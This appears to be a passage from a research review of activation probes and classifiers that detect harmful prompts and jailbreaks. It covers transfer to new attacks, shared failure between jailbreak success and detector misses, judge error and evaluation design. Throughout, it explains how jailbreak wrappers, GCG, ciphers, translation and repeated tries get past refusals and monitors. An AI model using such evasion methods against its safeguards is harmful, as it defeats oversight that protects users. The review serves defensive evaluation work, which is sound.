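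*The Illusion of Intent* (2026) tested whether probes depend on particular words by deleting those that best predicted whether a prompt was harmful. On several models, the probes' AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10.

An AUROC below 0.10 means the probe scored a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one less than 10% of the time, which is far worse than guessing. The probe could still separate the two groups but ranked them in the wrong order. Reversing its scores would have raised the AUROC above 0.90 on the edited prompts but lowered it to 0 on the original ones, so a developer couldn't fix the probe that way.

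This is strong evidence that the probes depended on the deleted words. But if they had only counted harmful words, deleting those words should have left the two groups with similar scores and an AUROC near 0.5. The editing may have lowered the harmful prompts' scores below those of ordinary harmless prompts, perhaps by changing their length or grammar.

Deleting words can also remove the harmful request. Without the word "bomb", a question about how to build a bomb is no longer a request for anything dangerous, so a detector should give it a low score. *The Illusion of Intent* includes a fairer test that uses pairs of prompts with shared vocabulary but different intent. For example, one prompt might be about preventing a burglary and the other about committing one. Standard probes performed poorly on these pairs too, but training on such pairs helped substantially in a small pilot study.

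*They Infer What You Meant* (2026) provides some evidence that probes can detect meaning without relying on keywords. It tested whether a probe could identify what a speaker meant from wording that was not in the training data. A word-count classifier had an accuracy of 0.48, about the same as guessing, while a probe on activations reached at least 0.98 in the later layers. However, the study tested communicative intent in general, not harm.

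### More data, more layers and better pooling

Training on more varied data probably helps a great deal. Fomin tested linear probes on the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, as did Wang and colleagues, and neither included AdvBench in the training data. Probes trained on a single set of harmful requests caught 15.2% and 41.7% of AdvBench and flagged 5.8% and 14.0% of the harmless Dolly prompts. The probe trained on Fomin's many datasets caught 90.8% of AdvBench and flagged only 0.4% of the Dolly prompts. This improvement is too large to dismiss, although the studies also differed in other ways, such as the exact token whose activations they used.

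The benefit of adding training data depends on whether it resembles the new prompts, and developers can't collect examples that resemble an attack method nobody has invented yet. Fomin's probe still caught only 42.8% of HarmBench prompts. When both AdvBench and HarmBench were left out of training, accuracy on the two together fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, so training on one had been helping the probe detect the other.

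Fomin also tried seven ways of making better use of the same data, such as giving small datasets more weight or removing the directions that best identified a dataset. The best raised accuracy by 0.7 points, far too little to close the gap, and the worst lowered it by 1.75 points.

Changing the layer that a probe read made less difference than adding data. Wang and colleagues compared the first, middle and last layers of three models, and their probes caught between 23% and 46% of AdvBench prompts. Fomin's probes detected between 43% and 46% of HarmBench prompts across five layers when they read the last token of the user's message. Reading the final formatting token instead raised detection to 65%, but cut detection of malicious emails from 71% to 29%. These tests used one layer at a time. Kirch and colleagues averaged all layers and still found poor transfer, though their probes predicted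 whether an attack would succeed.

The case for better pooling is mixed. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, changed the training rule of Anthropic's 2026 probe, which gives most weight to the passages with the highest scores. They argue that this lets a few technical terms trigger a false alarm. Their version takes the smoothed logits over 16 tokens, as before, but averages the eight highest:

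exchange logit = (1/8) × sum of the eight highest smoothed logits

It also penalizes uneven scores in harmless exchanges. The aim is to require evidence from several places in the text. But neighboring windows overlap, so one token with an extreme score appears in 16 of them and could still raise all eight.

On biology conversations, the change improved the detection rate by 35.55% relative to strong earlier probes, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Part of the test used the 7,000 red-team exchanges from Anthropic's study, but the probes read activations from open models such as Llama and Qwen, which had not produced the answers. On a broader set of high-stakes conversations, the new rule improved log-space AUROC by only 0.3 to 1.1 points over Anthropic's rule, and other probes sometimes did better.

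He, Sel and colleagues also tested a more clearly new attack. They fine-tuned models to understand ciphers that replace individual characters, then applied probes trained on the original models, without retraining the probes. The AUROC was about 0.99, though this result applies only to models that have learned to read the cipher. SALO also caught most jailbreaks that used methods absent from its training data, so transfer to new methods is possible.

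Another option is to ask the model about the prompt before reading its activations, as Anthropic's suffix probe does. Wang and colleagues got good results by asking models directly, which is a reason to expect this approach to transfer better to new attacks. But the suffix probe did no better overall than Anthropic's moving-average probe, which needs less compute.

### Failure on new attacks and failure on successful ones

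A detector can miss a new jailbreak because its training data contained nothing similar, or because the change that got past refusal also hid the harm from the detector. The table gives invented miss rates for a detector with only one of these problems.

| Attempt | Only novelty causes misses | Only success causes misses |
|---|---|---|
| Known method, model refused | 5% | 5% |
| Known method, model answered | 5% | 40% |
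| New method, model refused | 40% | 5% |
| New method, model answered | 40% | 40% |

A test that compares failed attempts by known methods with successful attempts by new ones would give 5% and 40% in both cases. Researchers therefore need to compare new methods with known ones among attempts that had the same outcome, as well as successes with failures by the same method.

Most of the evidence here concerns unfamiliar prompts rather than successful attacks. The probes that Wang and colleagues tested missed most plain requests from AdvBench. Attack success can't explain those misses, because the requests contain no jailbreak and chat models usually refuse them. Fomin's results are also mainly about unfamiliar data, although some of the jailbreaks may have worked. *The Illusion of Intent* uses edited prompts to test whether detectors depend on specific words.

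Kirch and colleagues recorded whether each attack succeeded, but their probes were predicting that success, so an error wasn't necessarily a failure to detect harm. Their dataset could still help separate the two causes. Someone could train a harm detector with one attack method left out, add harmless prompts in the same disguises, and compare the detector's miss rates on successful and failed attacks that used the omitted method.

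The small GCG experiment with SALO comes closest to such a comparison, because SALO was not trained on GCG attacks. It caught nearly all the attempts, whether or not they succeeded, so neither the attack's novelty nor its success caused many misses on that model.

The right response to a missed attack depends on why the detector missed it. If the attack was simply unlike the training data, adding examples of it should help, at least until the next new method appears. If the attack removed the sign of harm from the activations that the detector reads, retraining may only teach the detector to recognize features of that attack rather than harm. The developer would then need to use activations from other tokens or layers, or add a text classifier.

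## What the tests did not measure

A third view is that we can't yet tell from the published tests which of the other two is right. Few studies compare how often a detector misses successful and failed attempts by the same attack method, and two that came close had conflicting results. SALO caught nearly all the GCG attacks that worked, while the detector in an August 2026 audit by Luo and colleagues missed most successful attacks.

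### An audit of intent and outcome

Luo and colleagues argue that a detector that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones won't necessarily catch the attacks that succeed. Researchers usually measure how well it separates the prompts and assume that it will also catch those attacks. Harmful intent is a property of the prompt, but success also depends on which model answers, how it picks its words and who judges the answer. A score computed before the model writes anything could therefore measure intent well and still be lowest for the attacks that work.

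Their detector reads attention weights, the numbers that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. Detectors of this type usually take their readings at places that depend on the prompt, so a jailbreak wrapper changes both the content and the point of measurement. Active Attention Probing, the method they introduce, avoids this by inserting three learned vectors, or markers, among the developer's instructions at the start of the input. Each attention head then gives one reading:

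reading = sum of the attention weights from the last input token to the three markers

A set of decision trees computes a score from the readings of 20 heads. The researchers trained the trees on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, then tested them on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests from another collection. They tested each request both plain and inside one of five wrappers, such as a role-play or a claim of special authority. Llama 3.1 8B answered without the markers, and Llama Guard 3 judged the answers.

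Wrapping the harmful requests raised the share that drew harmful answers from 5% to 27%. It also lowered the detector's AUROC on harmful versus harmless requests from 0.936 to 0.803. The table shows the results for the 100 wrapped harmful requests, at a threshold that flagged 5.7% of a separate set of harmless prompts.

| Outcome | Flagged | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack failed | 31 | 42 | 57.5% |
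| Attack succeeded | 4 | 23 | 85.2% |

The detector missed 45% of the same harmful requests when they had no wrapper. If success had made no difference, it would have missed about 18 of the 27 successful attacks, but it missed 23. Both comparisons suggest that a successful jailbreak also misleads the detector. The detector still reduced the number of harmful answers from 27 to 23.

Luo and colleagues also report an "outcome AUROC", the probability that a randomly chosen successful attack scores above a randomly chosen failed one. It was 0.220, so successful attacks usually had the lower scores. A value of 0.5 would not be a concern, but one well below 0.5 is, because raising the detection threshold lets the successful attacks through first.

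Among the plain harmful requests, the five that Llama answered also tended to have low scores, with an outcome AUROC of 0.128, so the wrappers were not the only cause of low scores. Kwon's small experiment had a similar result.

The internal readings did contain information about whether an attack succeeded. A new classifier trained on the outcomes had an AUROC of 0.930, and 0.875 on wrappers left out of its training. It transferred much better than the classifiers Kirch and colleagues tested, although these five wrappers probably resemble one another more than the 35 methods in that study do.

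The audit is only indirect evidence about activation probes, because attention weights are not themselves activations, though the model computes them from activations. A second score, adapted from HiddenDetect and based on the model's hidden states, had a similar outcome AUROC of 0.248. Llama Guard, applied to the prompt text, had an outcome AUROC of 0.507, so its scores had almost no relation to whether attacks succeeded.

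Results also varied with the model and the attack. On Llama, the outcome AUROC was 0.19 for GCG but 0.48 for PAIR. On Mistral, which answered 68% of the harmful requests even without a wrapper, the outcome AUROC was 0.49. Across 23 combinations, 12 values were clearly below 0.5 and none was clearly above.

No person checked the outcomes. A second automated judge, Qwen3-14B, confirmed only 14 of the 27 successes, although the outcome AUROC using its labels was still 0.220. The audit is therefore good evidence that shared failure can happen, but it can't show how common it is among activation-based detectors.

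### What other tests leave out

Most other tests lack at least one part of this comparison.

- JBShield's accuracy combines attempts that worked with attempts that failed.
- The red-team prompts in Anthropic's 2025 test had worked on Claude 3.5 models, while the probes read Claude 3 Sonnet.
- A classifier, Llama Guard 3, decided which attacks succeeded in the test of Hidden State Filtering.
- Google's narrative rewrites were a static test.
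- Xu, in *The Geometry of Jailbreaks*, reports a high AUROC for a detector that gives many false alarms at its threshold.

In other cases, the missing information may exist but is unpublished. Anthropic doesn't state the denominator of its 1.4% attack success rate, Google doesn't make clear where it applied its check for harmful answers, and several academic papers describe no such check.

The method used to judge whether an attack succeeded can greatly change the result. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* tested an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The attack's success rate was 96.0% when judged by a search for refusal phrases, but only 2.7% when judged by a language model with a scoring rubric. The researchers read 50 of the answers and found that 31 just translated the request back into English. The tests of Latent Guard and EEG-Defender also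 used refusal phrases to identify successes, so some of the attacks they counted as successful may have produced equally useless answers.

Better judges also make many errors on difficult answers. *JailMeter* (2026) compared several judges with human labels on answers that contained no open refusal. The HarmBench judge, which Kirch and colleagues used, had a precision of 52.7%, so people rejected almost half of the answers it counted as successes. If a detector missed 40% of the attacks that succeed and 5% of the attacks that fail, a judge with that precision would put its miss rate on successful attacks at about 23% instead of 40%.

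### How a high AUROC can hide weak detection

In a small study, Xu tested a detector meant to tell harmful answers from refusals in Llama 3.2 1B. The detector averaged the activations of the answer's first eight tokens and compared the result with stored examples. On a test set of 14 harmful answers and 226 refusals, it had an AUROC of 0.960 but an AUPRC of 0.587.

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful items that the detector flags. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision. Because 14 of the 240 answers were harmful, random scores would give an AUPRC of about 0.06, so 0.587 is far better than guessing.

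The study's accuracy of 0.883 and F1 score of 0.481 imply that the detector caught 13 of the 14 harmful answers but also flagged 27 refusals, about 12% of them. About two thirds of its flags were wrong. Blocking a refusal does little damage, but a detector that flagged harmless exchanges at the same rate would be unusable. If one exchange in 10,000 were harmful, fewer than one in 1,000 of its flags would be correct.

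### Attacks selected for getting past a text classifier

The source of the attacks can also distort a comparison between detectors. Red-teamers in Anthropic's programs attacked models guarded by text classifiers and revised their prompts until something worked. This selected for prompts that those classifiers handled badly, but not for prompts that the probes would miss.

Testing detectors only on attacks that got past a text classifier makes that classifier look worse than it is. Suppose the text classifier and a probe each miss 10% of working attacks, and their errors are independent. Of 1,000 working attacks, 100 get past the text classifier. On those 100, the text classifier misses all of them and the probe misses about 10, so the probe appears ten times better even though the two are equally good on the original 1,000. The distortion is smaller if the test set also includes blocked attempts,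 or if the text classifier in the comparison differs from the one the attackers faced.

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) found that, in tests of language understanding, questions people had written to defeat a particular model lowered most models' scores but lowered that model's score disproportionately. When the researchers instead used a model to filter out easy questions, human labelers disagreed on an unusually large share of those that remained. Prompts that get past a text classifier may similarly include many borderline cases, which would make the comparison depend more on the judge.

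Cunningham and colleagues state that the red-teamers in their 2025 study had been attacking other classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, attackers may have selected some of the 7,000 exchanges for getting past the same text classifiers that the probe was compared with. The two text classifiers in the static comparison had earlier guarded Claude Opus 4 during a red-teaming campaign, and the paper doesn't say which campaigns supplied the exchanges. The probe almost matched the larger text classifier, so if this selection gave the probe even a modest advantage, it could be the weaker detector on other attacks.

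Researchers can avoid this problem by collecting attacks against the model with no detector running. Those attacks would still be selected for getting past the model's refusal, but those are the attacks the test is meant to study. Or researchers could ask red-teamers to spend equal effort attacking each detector, then test both detectors on both sets of attacks.

### A study that could decide

A decisive study would use one protected model and a detector that reads that model's activations. With the detector switched off, researchers would attack the model using several methods the detector was not trained on, and save every answer. They would also send the same requests without a jailbreak, to identify those the model answers anyway.

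People would then judge the answers without knowing which prompts the detector had flagged. They would need relevant expertise, since a wrong recipe can look convincing to a layperson. Several people should judge each answer, because human labels are imperfect too. In one of the collections that Mu used, three annotators had an agreement score of 0.823, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

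The researchers would fix the threshold in advance on real traffic. The choice of harmless prompts matters. When Luo and colleagues set their threshold to flag 1% of one set of harmless prompts, it was higher than every score in the jailbreak test, so the detector flagged nothing. Measuring a low false-positive rate also takes a lot of traffic. If a detector flags 10 of 10,000 harmless prompts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18%.

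For each attack method, the study would report how many attempts the model refused, how many it answered harmfully, and how many of each the detector flagged. Useless answers would count as refusals. The table shows two possible results for 1,000 attempts.

| | Independent failures: flagged | Independent failures: missed | Shared failures: flagged | Shared failures: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
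| Model refused | 720 | 80 | 800 | 0 |
| Model answered | 180 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| All attempts | 900 | 100 | 900 | 100 |

Suppose a model answers 20% of jailbreak attempts and a detector misses 10% of all attempts. If the failures are independent, the detector misses 10% of successful jailbreaks and reduces the attack success rate from 20% to 2%. If the model answers every attempt that the detector misses, the detector misses 50% of successful jailbreaks and reduces the attack success rate only to 10%.

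One way to summarize the difference is to compare the number of harmful answers missed with the number expected under independence:

overlap = share answered and missed / (share answered × share missed)

The overlap is 1 when failures are independent and 5 in the shared case above. For the audit by Luo and colleagues, it is 0.23 / (0.27 × 0.65), or about 1.3. The maximum for those success and miss rates is about 1.5, so the overlap was substantial. A detector that misses 90% of attacks, whether or not they get past the model's refusal, would have an overlap of 1, so that score doesn't mean a detector is good.

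Each method needs its own table because combining methods can create an apparent link between an attack's success and the detector missing it. Suppose the model answers 50 of 500 attempts by one method and 350 of 500 by another. The detector misses 2% of the first method's attempts and 40% of the second's, whether or not the model answers. Combined, the detector misses about 35% of successful attempts and 11.5% of failed ones, although success makes no difference within either method. This effect explains part of the reversal that Luo and colleagues found. When they adjusted for the type of wrapper, the outcome AUROC rose from 0.220 to 0.333, still well below 0.5.

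The study should also include harmless requests in the same disguises, as the audit by Luo and colleagues did.

### Repeated attempts

If a model answers a prompt with probability *p* each time, and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one answer in *K* tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K

A detector that reads only the prompt will normally give the same prompt the same score each time, so an attacker whose prompt it misses can keep trying until the model answers. If the model has a 1% chance of answering on each try, 90 tries give a 60% chance of at least one answer. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* sent 50 unmodified harmful requests 100 times each to Llama 2. For half of the requests, the rubric-based judge found at least one harmful answer.

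A decisive study should therefore send each prompt several times. But extra tries give an automated judge more chances to make a mistake. The most accurate judge in Mu's comparison wrongly accepted 3.9% of failed answers in the harder set. If its errors were independent, it would wrongly accept at least one of 100 such answers about 98% of the time. Human checks matter most when researchers keep only the highest-scoring of many answers.

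### How many successful attacks are enough

If a detector flags 95 of 100 successful jailbreaks, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate is roughly 89% to 98%, so it could miss anywhere from 2% to 11% of such attacks. If it flags 950 of 1,000, the interval narrows to about 93.5% to 96%.

Comparing a detector's miss rates on successful and failed attacks takes more data than roughly estimating one rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between miss rates of 5% and 15%, researchers would need about 140 successful and 140 failed attempts for each attack method. In SALO's GCG experiment, 18 attacks succeeded and 52 failed, and the detector missed one successful attack and no failed ones. A single random miss would fall on a successful attack 26% of the time, so this result can't show whether success made a miss more likely.

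These calculations assume that the attacks are independent, but many tests reuse a few requests or small variations of one prompt. If the 100 successes are so similar that they provide only as much information as 25 independent ones, the interval for a 95% detection rate widens to about 79% to 99%. In the audit by Luo and colleagues, the 23 combinations of models, attacks and judges shared one pool of 200 requests. The researchers estimated that these combinations provided only as much information as about 2.5 independent results.

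### Attacks aimed at the detector, and errors in the code

Anthropic's live test did not separate the effect of the activation-based detector from that of a text classifier. After the static test, researchers would need to have the same red-teamers attack the model with the detector running and record when it stops them. They would then need to repeat this with a text classifier in place of the detector, at the same false-positive rate and with the same amount of red-teaming effort.

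Outside researchers should also be able to check the results for each attempt. Mitra (2026) reported in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* that a probe reading the start of the answer stopped nearly all prefilling attacks, but later added a note that errors in the evaluation code had left the experimental results unsupported. Luo and colleagues found that their software had matched some answers and scores to the wrong requests in five attack tests. Correcting the results did not change their conclusions. Their public files include the analysis code and summary figures but omit the harmful prompts and answers, so other researchers can check the calculations but can't judge the answers again. A study of dangerous requests could instead give independent reviewers private access to the answers and publish only the verdict and detector score for each attempt.
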